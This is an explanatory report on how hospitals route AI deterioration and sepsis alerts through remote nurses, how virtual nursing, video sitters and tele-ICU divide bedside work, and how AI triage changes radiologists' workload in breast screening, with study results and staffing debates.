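Much of what nurses measure on a round goes into the patient's electronic record, along with laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs. Software can read the record every hour and estimate which patients are about to get worse. The alert could go to the patient's own nurse or doctor, but both are busy with other patients and may already ignore many alerts. Two US health systems, Kaiser Permanente in northern California and Duke in North Carolina, instead send it to a specialised nurse elsewhere, who reads the record and then contacts a colleague. Like a telemetry technician, this nurse can't see the patient, but has clinical training and far more information than a heart trace.

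### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes the model as a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability, which Kaiser fitted to 649,418 hospital stays. It uses vital signs, laboratory tests, neurological status, long-term illnesses, time in hospital and the patient's wishes about resuscitation. The software takes over adding up an early warning score, but staff still have to do the rounds, examine the patient and record the results.

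The software sends an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%, or about one in 12, so false alerts are common. It produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or six a day in a hospital with 210 ward patients, which is far fewer than bedside alarms produce. Keeping alerts this rare limits sensitivity to 49%, so ward staff have to notice the other half of the deteriorating patients without the software's help.

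Kaiser first tried the system at two hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. Before extending it to another 19, Kaiser took the scores off the ward screens to limit alert fatigue and set up a team of remote nurses. An alert now leads to these steps:

1. A remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and decides whether the alert needs a response.
2. If it does, the remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, and the two go through the case together.
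3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or call in palliative care specialists, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps checking the record to make sure that staff have followed the procedure.

The rapid response nurse has no regular patients, so the remote nurse doesn't have to wait for somebody on the ward to be free. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), each hospital needed 4.2 full-time nurses for this role, enough to keep one on duty around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. The rapid response nurse has three hours to assess the patient and consult the doctor. That is workable because the alerts predict deterioration 12 hours ahead, though it would be far too slow for a bedside alarm. Compliance with the procedure has stayed above 90%.

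The 19 hospitals started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues calculated which patients would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not yet have the programme, and compared them with patients who triggered one at hospitals that did. Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays.

| Outcome for patients who reached the threshold | Programme running (15,487 stays) | Programme not yet running (28,462 stays) |
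|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care during the stay | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Alive, out of hospital and not readmitted 30 days after the alert | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

About one in five patients in the comparison group died within 30 days, so even patients who did not deteriorate within 12 hours of an alert were often very ill. After adjusting for age, severity of illness and trends over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the programme reduced the risk of death within 30 days by 16% (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). They estimated that this avoided three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year, although three per 1,000 of Kaiser's 153,000 annual ward stays is closer to 460. Deaths did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert, as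 they might have if staff had neglected them to attend to those who did.

The study's main weakness is that it was not a randomised trial. Only the first three hospitals started in a random order, and practical considerations determined when the rest did. The programme also included staff training and new procedures for palliative care. The team could not find out what clinicians did differently. Staff measured vital signs about as often as before, gave similar treatments, and changed patients' resuscitation instructions at a similar rate. Patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer of them died. The team could not rule out a general change in hospital culture as the cause.

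AHRQ's account wrongly describes the two pilot hospitals as the ones that received the programme. Escobar and colleagues left the pilot hospitals out of the main analysis because staff there had followed a different procedure. Kaiser had tried showing scores on the ward's own screens and showing them only to a remote nurse, but unfortunately the published results don't compare the two arrangements.

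Martinez and colleagues evaluated the programme again in 2022, using 11,723 cases and controls from all 21 hospitals. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a review that covers their work, reports that the programme helped staff manage high-risk patients early and standardised the work of rapid response teams. These findings concern how staff work and add little to the evidence on deaths.

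### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but no single test identifies sepsis. Duke University Hospital built a deep learning model, Sepsis Watch, to predict which emergency department patients would meet its definition of sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff use it. An app displays each patient as a coloured card: black for patients who already meet the definition, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. A rapid response nurse outside the department watches the cards, reads the chart of every patient with a black or red card, and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff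 complete a standard set of tests and treatments.

Duke chose this arrangement because experience with an earlier warning system suggested that frontline staff with alert fatigue might be the wrong people to receive alerts, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Bedoya and colleagues evaluated an automated version of the National Early Warning Score. According to a summary by Escobar and colleagues, the automated score made no difference to deaths or intensive care admissions, and ward nurses largely ignored it.

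Someone still had to persuade the emergency doctors to listen. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work". They argue that a new AI system disrupts a workplace's relationships and routines, and that somebody has to repair them before the system can work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this. Elish and Watkins consider such work undervalued, partly because it is hard to see.

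Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses had worked out for themselves when and how to call. They avoided the end of a shift and grouped patients from one part of the department into a single call. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a recorded talk with Duke staff, also mentions that nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules. Many started by asking whether it was a good time. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests already under way to show that this was not a "cold call".

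Explaining the score was harder, because the app showed no reasons for it. Dina Sarro, one of the Duke nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why a patient needed attention, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Some doctors had never heard of the programme and wanted to know who was calling. Others worried about being sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

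The nurses were also uncomfortable calling about patients they had never met. One nurse would not argue with a doctor who said a patient did not have sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was "looking at a computer screen". When a newly arrived patient's chart was nearly empty, nurses often waited for more results before phoning, even though the model was already accurate within the first hour. Sandhu and colleagues treat these waits as a safety problem that training or a different procedure should solve. The interviews don't show how long nurses waited or whether any patient suffered as a result, but the missing context clearly slowed the nurses down.

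One doctor said that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If that is right, the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion and sending it back to them. CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry from the record, also relies on what clinicians do, but it passes that information to other people. Another doctor described the Sepsis Watch calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", particularly when they contained nothing new. Even so, doctors said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person on the phone.

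Duke responded by dropping the calls about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It could have done this from the start, since a nurse could see from the chart that treatment had begun.

The nurses generally liked their new role. One preferred it to walking round a unit turning and cleaning patients, because it let the nurse think differently. This fits poorly with Bainbridge's description of an operator left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. However, three of the eight nurses had helped to develop the programme and may have been unusually keen on it.

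There is much less evidence on whether Sepsis Watch helped patients. The nurses believed it improved detection and treatment. The doctors were less sure, and several thought emergency doctors at a large teaching hospital were already good at spotting sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that about 14 patients a day met the sepsis definition during the six-month pilot and another seven were at high risk. It also states that the programme led to more patients receiving the standard care. But the percentages it cites, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, come from before the launch, so they can't show an improvement.

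### Alerts that go straight to clinicians

Epic, which makes record software for many US hospitals, supplies its own sepsis model, whose alerts hospitals can send directly to the staff treating the patient. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Outside researchers found the model much less accurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reports an AUC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

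A nurse who reviewed the model's alerts before they reached the ward could have dismissed some of the false ones, but would have received no alerts for the patients the model missed.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The area under the curve had risen to between 0.82 and 0.92, but the positive predictive value was still low and the model still produced a great many alerts. The study recommends that hospitals set up procedures to handle false positives and silence some alerts. Kaiser's model has an area under the curve of 0.82, no better than the new Epic model's, though the two predict different things and the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Kaiser's results may therefore owe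 more to its high threshold and to what staff do after an alert than to unusually good predictions.

Direct alerts sometimes change treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 patients in one emergency department in 2019. Clinicians received Epic's alerts for about half of the patients, and the software silenced the alerts for the others. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, even though the study predates the improved model.

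In another trial, by Scott and colleagues, direct alerts made practically no difference. The order in which hospitals began showing clinicians an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, was random. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, gives the main treatment result as 39.0% against 38.9%. The alerts didn't speed up antibiotics or prevent shock either.

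Nahass and colleagues evaluated a more drastic arrangement, in which the alert called the rapid response team automatically, without anyone first reading the chart to decide whether the team should come. According to Xi's (2026) summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, the team went out more often and fewer patients died in hospital. This is an association, so something else may have reduced deaths, but the result makes it harder to argue that alerts save lives only if a nurse screens them first.

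### What the nurse adds

The nurse in the middle could be useful for several reasons, and the two programmes rely on them to different degrees.

Both programmes originally routed alerts through nurses to filter them. Kaiser kept scores off ward screens, which spared ward staff the alerts that needed no action. However, it is unclear how many alerts the remote nurses dismiss, and much of the filtering happens at the 8% threshold, before they see anything. Duke's original procedure gave nurses little room to filter because they had to call about every black or red card. They could group patients to interrupt less often, but they still had to discuss the same number of patients.

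The nurse also adds context, but only from the patient's record. This is useful to a rapid response nurse who has never heard of the patient, but much less useful to an emergency doctor who examined the patient an hour ago. To find out what the record lacks, Kaiser sends a second nurse to the bedside before anyone decides on treatment. Duke's procedure relies on the doctor to supply that information, which works if the doctor has seen the patient recently and has time to talk.

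Kaiser's nurses have more authority than Duke's. At Kaiser, the assessment has a deadline, someone checks whether it took place, and the hospital has agreed in advance what should happen. Duke's nurses could follow up on treatment only after a doctor had agreed that the patient probably had sepsis. They had to rely on persuasion, and one thought a doctor would react badly if a nurse they had never met told them to start antibiotics. Much of the repair work that Elish and Watkins describe is what people do when they are responsible for an alert but have no power to act on it. Some intensive care nurses in Hangzhou had a similar complaint.

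No study cited here separates the nurse's effect from the model's. Gallo and colleagues come closest to separating the prediction from the response. The October 2026 review also covers their study. At their hospital, a high score on the Epic Deterioration Index, another of Epic's models, led to a short meeting between the patient's nurse and doctor. The study compared patients who scored just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the meeting. The share of patients whose care had to be escalated was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold.

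Gallo's result suggests that a response can make a difference for patients at the same predicted risk. It applies only to patients near the threshold and doesn't show whether the alert alone would have been enough. Fewer escalations are an improvement only if the patients didn't need them. With CONCERN, for example, deaths fell while transfers to intensive care rose.

An older randomised trial gives reason for caution about Kaiser's results. When Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team, patients went home sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not fall. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that this trial was more rigorous than their own study, though it was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

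Two completed Columbia University trials, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* and *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, compare sending sepsis alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians and to both. They should help to show whether the recipient matters, but they don't test having a specialist read the record before anyone else hears about the alert. To measure that, a hospital would have to randomly assign alerts to go either through a remote nurse or straight to the rapid response team.

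The answer would matter most to smaller hospitals. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many others could do the same. Nahass and colleagues' system had no nurse reading the chart, but someone still went to the patient. A hospital that can pay for only one extra nurse should probably choose one who can go to the bedside, though the evidence is indirect.

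## Virtual nurses, remote sitters and delegated checks

A hospital can separate watching a patient from caring for one without automating either task. A nurse can ask an assistant to take the vital signs, a technician can watch a confused patient on a screen, and a nurse in another building can complete an admission by video. A person still does the watching, so if the bedside nurse ends up knowing less about the patient, the cause is the division of labour, not automation.

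| Change | Who takes on the work | Who gives it up | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated vital signs | Nursing assistants | Registered nurses | Late and missed checks, responses to very abnormal scores, deaths |
| Remote sitting | Technicians watching several patients by video | Sitters at the bedside | Falls, use of bedside sitters, cost |
| Virtual nursing | Nurses working by video | Bedside nurses, who hand over admissions, discharges and teaching | Nurses' opinions, deaths, length of stay |
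| Remote intensive care | Specialists working by video | Often nobody, since the local team keeps its work | Deaths, length of stay |

### Assistants who take the vital signs

Nursing assistants in England need no formal training or registration, yet they take many of the vital signs on general wards. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk*, interviewed 16 registered nurses at a London hospital about this practice. One described assistants who measure ten patients in a row, which can take an hour, and then report all the results together. If the first patient's score is high, the nurse may not hear about it for an hour, whereas a wearable sensor would send an alert within minutes.

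The nurses also distrusted some of the numbers, especially the breathing rate, which staff have to count by watching the patient. One nurse had seen two assistants record very different rates for the same patient and wondered whether the first had counted at all, but had no way to check. Nurses said registered staff sometimes made up the number too. The researchers didn't interview any assistants, who might have explained why they save up their results.

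Unlike a sensor, an assistant may notice that someone looks grey, but this helps only if the assistant realises it matters and tells the nurse. At the London hospital, software partly made up for missed reports by letting a critical care outreach team see high scores in the electronic system. The team often phoned the ward even if the ward nurse hadn't called.

Larger studies measure how many staff a ward has but don't record who took each reading. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) examined 2.9 million sets of vital signs from 32 wards of one English hospital. It counted a check as missed if it was overdue by more than two-thirds of the interval set by the patient's early warning score, so an hourly check was missed if more than 100 minutes passed. Staff missed 17% of all checks and 44% of those for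 the sickest patients.

An extra hour of assistants' time per patient per day was associated with a 4.6% lower rate of missed checks, compared with 1.7% for an extra hour of registered nurses' time. For the sickest patients, the association was about the same for nurses' time, but there was none for assistants' time. Assistants therefore seem to help with routine checks, but they don't seem to help with the checks that matter most, those on the sickest patients, or to free nurses to do them.

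The effects are small, however. Wards averaged 4.75 hours of registered nurses' time per patient per day. Adding another hour, about a fifth more, would reduce missed checks on the sickest patients by less than one percentage point. Nurses may also skip some checks deliberately, for example to let a patient sleep. The recommended intervals come from expert opinion, not direct evidence.

*The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond* (Smith, Redfern and colleagues, 2020) used the same hospital's records to study what happened after a very high score. It counted a failure to respond if, within four hours, the patient had neither improved, nor moved to intensive care, nor started end-of-life care. By that measure, staff failed to respond to half of these scores. The true share is probably lower, because the measure also counts patients who were treated promptly but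 were still ill four hours later.

Each additional hour of registered nurses' time was associated with about 2% fewer failures, while the 1% estimate for assistants could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues conclude that assistants can't substitute for nurses here. That is plausible, because an assistant usually has to ask a nurse before acting, but the two estimates are too close to establish it.

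The evidence on deaths is mixed. In the same hospital, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) linked each day with fewer registered nurses than usual for the ward to a 3% higher risk of death, and each day with fewer assistants than usual to a 4% higher risk. More time from registered nurses was associated with fewer deaths, but more time from assistants was not.

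Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, studied 626,313 admissions to four hospital organisations. A day with too few registered nurses was associated with an 8% higher risk of death, and a day with too few assistants with a 7% higher risk. The proportion of registered nurses in the team made no detectable difference. Griffiths and colleagues warn against reading this as support for replacing nurses with assistants, because most earlier research found better results where registered nurses made up more of the team.

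The 2024 study also comes closest to isolating the effect of context, because temporary nurses have the same qualification as permanent ones but usually know the ward and its patients less well. Griffiths and colleagues estimated that filling a shortage with permanent registered nurses would reduce the risk of death by 7.7%, and filling it with temporary ones by 4.1%. Unfamiliarity with the ward could explain the difference, but hospitals may also call in temporary staff when a ward is already in trouble.

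### Sitters on a screen

A sitter stays beside a patient who is likely to fall or pull out a tube. Because one sitter per patient is expensive, some hospitals put a camera in the room and have a technician watch many patients at once. *UCHealth's virtual health center* describes one such programme at Colorado's largest health system. If a patient tries to get out of bed alone, the technician can tell the patient to wait and set off an alarm. By July 2023 the programme could watch 144 patients at a time, and managers had found that each technician could watch more patients than at first.

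UCHealth uses an AI risk model to identify the patients most likely to benefit. Its inputs include previous falls, bleeding disorders, alcohol withdrawal and frequent use of the call light. Another input is whether a nurse considers the patient impulsive, so the model still relies on someone who has spent time with the patient.

It is hard to tell how well remote sitters prevent falls, partly because falls are infrequent. *Watching without walls*, a review of electronic sitters from October 2026, puts the rate in hospitals at three to five per 1,000 patient-days. On a full 30-bed ward, that is one fall every seven to eleven days, so a study on a few wards could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. The review also cites Greeley and colleagues, who found only very weak evidence that bedside sitters prevent falls. Even if a study shows that remote sitters do as well as bedside sitters, then,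 they may not be preventing any falls.

Saving money is a large part of the appeal of remote sitters. Gaylord Specialty Healthcare, a 137-bed long-term hospital in Connecticut, introduced cameras partly to spend less on bedside sitters, and had one technician per shift watch them. *Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* compares falls, sitter use and costs over 20 months with the 20 months before. The two periods ran from June 2019 to September 2022, so the pandemic could have changed the patients and the staffing between them.

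In some newer systems, software also monitors the video. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, published in September 2026, uses hospital records to compare matched groups of patients. Matching can account for recorded risks, but not for those a nurse noticed and never wrote down. Software that recognises a fall brings help sooner, but to prevent one, it has to react as the patient starts to get up, and someone nearby has to reach the bed in time.

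Less is known about what patients think of the cameras than about what staff think. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from hospitals and care homes, and 86% of them focused on staff.

### Nurses on a screen

Virtual nurses talk to patients and staff by video. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of nurses who work with them. It surveyed 880 bedside nurses in 418 hospitals across ten US states between December 2023 and March 2024. Of these nurses, 53% said that virtual nurses observed patients, 45% that they handled admissions and discharges, and 37% that they taught patients about their care.

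| | Workload | Quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Improved a lot | 8% | 11% |
| Improved a little | 35% | 42% |
| No change | 47% | 43% |
| Got worse | 10% | 4% |

Most nurses therefore saw little or no benefit, though few thought virtual nurses did harm. The researchers could not analyse differences between hospitals, so some may run virtual nursing well and others badly. The survey also combines very different jobs. Many of the comments are about people watching for falls, who may not be nurses.

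In the comments, nurses described how a remote colleague can create work. An observer who sees a patient climbing out of bed has to call someone on the ward, and one nurse complained of somebody "watching someone on a screen and calling me 50 times". Others said that observers called too late or not at all. Bedside nurses also had to correct virtual nurses' paperwork and repeat what they had taught patients.

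The nurses disagreed most clearly about admissions. The nurse who admits a patient asks about medicines, previous illnesses and life at home, and fills in a long form. Some nurses were delighted to hand this over. One said it left time to settle patients in, examine them from head to toe and check their skin. Another said that virtual nurses save time on the form, "but then you don't really know your patient". Both could be right, because the examination and the interview provide different information. A bedside nurse could read the virtual nurse's notes afterwards, but that would use up some of the time saved.

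This comment is direct testimony that a nurse can lose context by handing over a routine task, and the task involved no automatic monitoring. It is only one nurse's opinion, and the survey did not measure how many others shared it.

In *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, Khairat and Clipper (2025) point out that the survey doesn't say whether virtual nurses could write directly in the patient's record, or whether they worked for the hospital or an outside company. If a virtual nurse can't write in the record, the bedside nurse has to enter everything again. Khairat and Clipper think virtual nursing works better for admissions and discharges, where it is clear who does what.

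The few results on patient outcomes are neutral. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a retrospective study that found no significant difference between virtual nursing and usual care in deaths, intensive care transfers or length of stay. The estimated death rate was 0.43 percentage points higher with virtual nursing (confidence interval −0.33 to 1.18). Another retrospective study, in emergency departments, found that virtual nurses left fewer parts of the admission form blank (0.2 per patient against 0.4) and had slightly fewer interruptions. This suggests better records, but doesn't show whether bedside nurses read them.

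### Remote intensive care

Remote intensive care brings in an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, by video. In *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*, Lilly, Cody and colleagues compared patients at an academic medical centre in Massachusetts before and after one such programme started. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that those treated once the programme was running were less likely to die and left hospital sooner. Staff also followed recommended practices more often, and patients had fewer preventable complications.

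The TELESCOPE trial, published in JAMA in 2024, found no such benefit. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, it randomised 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals. Half continued their usual care. In the others, a remote intensivist led a round with the local team every weekday to go through each patient's care plan. The programme also included treatment protocols, online training and monthly meetings about the unit's performance.

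| Outcome | Remote rounds (7,471 patients) | Usual care (7,759 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay in intensive care | 8.1 days | 7.1 days |
| Died in hospital | 41.6% | 40.2% |

After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with remote rounds, but the confidence interval ran from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer. The odds of death were 7% lower, with an interval from 22% lower to 12% higher. The results are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

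There are several possible reasons why the two studies disagree:

- **The work was different.** In Massachusetts, the remote team took part in care throughout the day. An outside specialist told American Medical News (2011) that the programme was "not just a camera", because it came with protocols, automatic prompts and alarms. In Brazil, the intensivist came for a scheduled round, which took place on only 68% of the eligible patient-days.
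- **The remote doctors in Brazil could only advise.** Local staff accepted 74% of about 152,000 recommendations. That is a high rate, but the other quarter may have included important ones.
- **The hospitals were different.** A patient who is ready to leave intensive care still needs a bed elsewhere, and no remote doctor can supply one. Nearly three-quarters of the trial's patients also arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began.
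- **The Massachusetts study had no randomised comparison.** Other improvements at the hospital could have contributed to its results.

*Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, a later observational study from Brazil, reports that COVID-19 patients whose remote rounds covered more of their days in intensive care were less likely to die there. A randomised trial of similar rounds in Brazil found no benefit, which suggests that the lack of randomisation matters. Units that held more rounds in the observational study may have been better organised.

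Neither TELESCOPE nor the Massachusetts study tests what happens when bedside staff give up routine monitoring. In TELESCOPE, the local team kept all its work and could also talk to a specialist. The trial shows that adding this kind of expertise doesn't reliably help, even when the team accepts most of the advice. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* describes a second trial, which adds support from other professions and a safety programme in 25 units. That trial was due to finish in January 2026.

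### The dispute over staffing

Hospitals present virtual nursing as a response to a shortage of nurses. Muir and colleagues cite a turnover of 16.4% among US hospital nurses in 2024, and hospital leaders hope that remote help will make bedside jobs bearable enough for nurses to stay. A remote job might also suit an experienced nurse who can no longer lift patients but can still advise a new graduate. But Khairat and Clipper warn that hours in front of a screen could shift burnout from bedside nurses to virtual ones.

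Hospitals also argue that fixed limits on patients per nurse do little to solve a shortage. The Wisconsin Hospital Association (2026) notes that California has had such limits for more than 20 years but has the seventh-lowest number of nurses per resident of any state. This is weak evidence, since that number also depends on how many hospital beds a state has and who lives there. The association also points out, more convincingly, that in January 2026 California delayed new limits for psychiatric hospitals that would have closed 800 beds at once.

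Nurses' unions generally want limits on remote help because they fear hospitals will use it to give each bedside nurse more patients. Suppose a nurse has five patients and a 12-hour shift, or 144 minutes for each patient. If a virtual nurse takes over 24 minutes of paperwork per patient, the bedside nurse gains two hours. The hospital can keep the nurse at five patients, who each get 24 more minutes of care, or add a sixth, in which case each patient gets 120 minutes of care, the same as before.

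With six patients, each still gets at least as much hands-on care as before, and the nurse's nominal workload is no higher. But the nurse has another person to get to know and no longer has paperwork that can be postponed in an emergency. If one patient deteriorates, the time now has to come from the physical care of the other five. This fits Bainbridge's warning about taking away the easy parts of a job, even if the patients are no sicker than before.

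No study cited here measured what hospitals did with the time they freed, but there are some clues. In the survey, one nurse wrote that "management is trying to count [virtual nurses] in the floor staffing ratio". Others said that cameras had replaced bedside sitters to save money. At the Massachusetts hospital, remote intensive care cost about $7.1 million to set up and $3 million to run. According to American Medical News, the hospital recovered this within a year because shorter stays let it treat more patients. Treating more patients may help those who get a bed sooner, but it doesn't add time at the bedside.

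The American Nurses Association says that virtual nurses should supplement in-person staff, not replace them. Khairat and Clipper note that US rules leave open whether virtual nurses count towards staffing ratios. Some recent bills would make it harder to count them. Florida's *SB 332* (2025) proposed minimum numbers of "direct care registered nurses", a phrase that would probably exclude a nurse in another building. Nevada's *SB182* (2025) would also have limited the number of patients per nursing assistant, which matters where assistants take vital signs. A ratio bill in Hawaii failed in 2026.

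Other proposals deal with AI directly. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would prohibit hospitals from relying solely on AI to decide staffing, admissions or discharges. It would also let nurses see the data and main factors behind any AI recommendation used in direct patient care, information the Duke nurses lacked when they phoned doctors about sepsis. Oregon passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops AI from using nursing titles, according to ANA-New York's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025).

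Maryland's governor approved a broader staffing law in April 2026. LegiScan's *MD SB411* (2026) says the law requires hospitals to set up staffing committees and follow a staffing plan. Managers will outnumber other employees on these committees, according to PolicyRisk's *Maryland SB 0411* (2026), but since October 2026 hospitals have also had to post each unit's plan and its actual staffing for every shift. If the postings list virtual nurses separately, staff and patients will be able to see whether the number of bedside nurses falls after a hospital introduces virtual ones.

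## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Ward studies rarely measure how difficult a nurse's cases are, or how well the nurse would cope without the sensors. Research on breast screening and colonoscopy comes closer to measuring both. In breast screening, AI can determine how much human attention each examination gets, so researchers can count what is left for people. In colonoscopy, doctors at some centres have worked with AI on some days and without it on others, so researchers can check whether the doctors' unaided work got worse.

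### One reader or two

Radiologists screen for breast cancer by reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each examination, and the clinic recalls the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which examinations need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

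Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the images before looking at the marks.

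A radiologist read every examination, even those with a score of 1, so AI did not clear anyone by itself. The reduction in workload came from dropping most of the second readings.

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false positives | 772 | 765 |
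| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls, but only seven more false positives.

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that the rate was 12% lower with AI (confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

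The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 11 fewer with AI, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that radiologists caught early, and others may never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the mildest non-invasive type than the other group.

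The trial also gives a rough measure of how the radiologists' work changed. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them look at it again. With AI, the number of readings almost halved but the number of meetings hardly changed, so difficult cases took up a larger share of the work. There were 33 meetings per 1,000 readings with AI and 18 without. The radiologists' results did not suffer, and they did not simply defer to the software. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk category, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them.

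### Examinations that nobody reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that at least one radiologist must still read every other examination, and that national guidelines determine whether a screening programme can use the software this way. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

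The company's main evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, reported in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Stefan Bunk co-founded Vara. The study tested AI as an aid to double reading, so radiologists still read every examination. The software also assessed every examination, so one can work out what would be left if nobody read the ones it tagged as normal.

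| | All examinations | Tagged normal | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 461,818 | 262,055 | 199,763 |
| Cancers found | 2,881 (6.2 per 1,000) | 45 (0.2 per 1,000) | 2,836 (14.2 per 1,000) |
| Went to a consensus conference | 11.8% | 5.1% | 20.4% |
| Led to a recall | 4.2% | 1.2% | 8.1% |

One in five of the remaining examinations would need a consensus conference, compared with fewer than one in eight before, so the average case would be harder.

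The remaining work would also take longer per examination. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The slowest were those that triggered the "safety net", an alert shown when a radiologist had judged normal an examination the software considered highly suspicious. These took a median of 99 seconds, against 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal.

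Eisemann and colleagues calculate that automatic clearing would cut the reading workload by 56.7%, measured by number of examinations. Based on the average times, it would cut reading time by only about 43% and lengthen the average reading from about 51 seconds to 67. These time estimates are approximate because the tag may have encouraged radiologists to read quickly.

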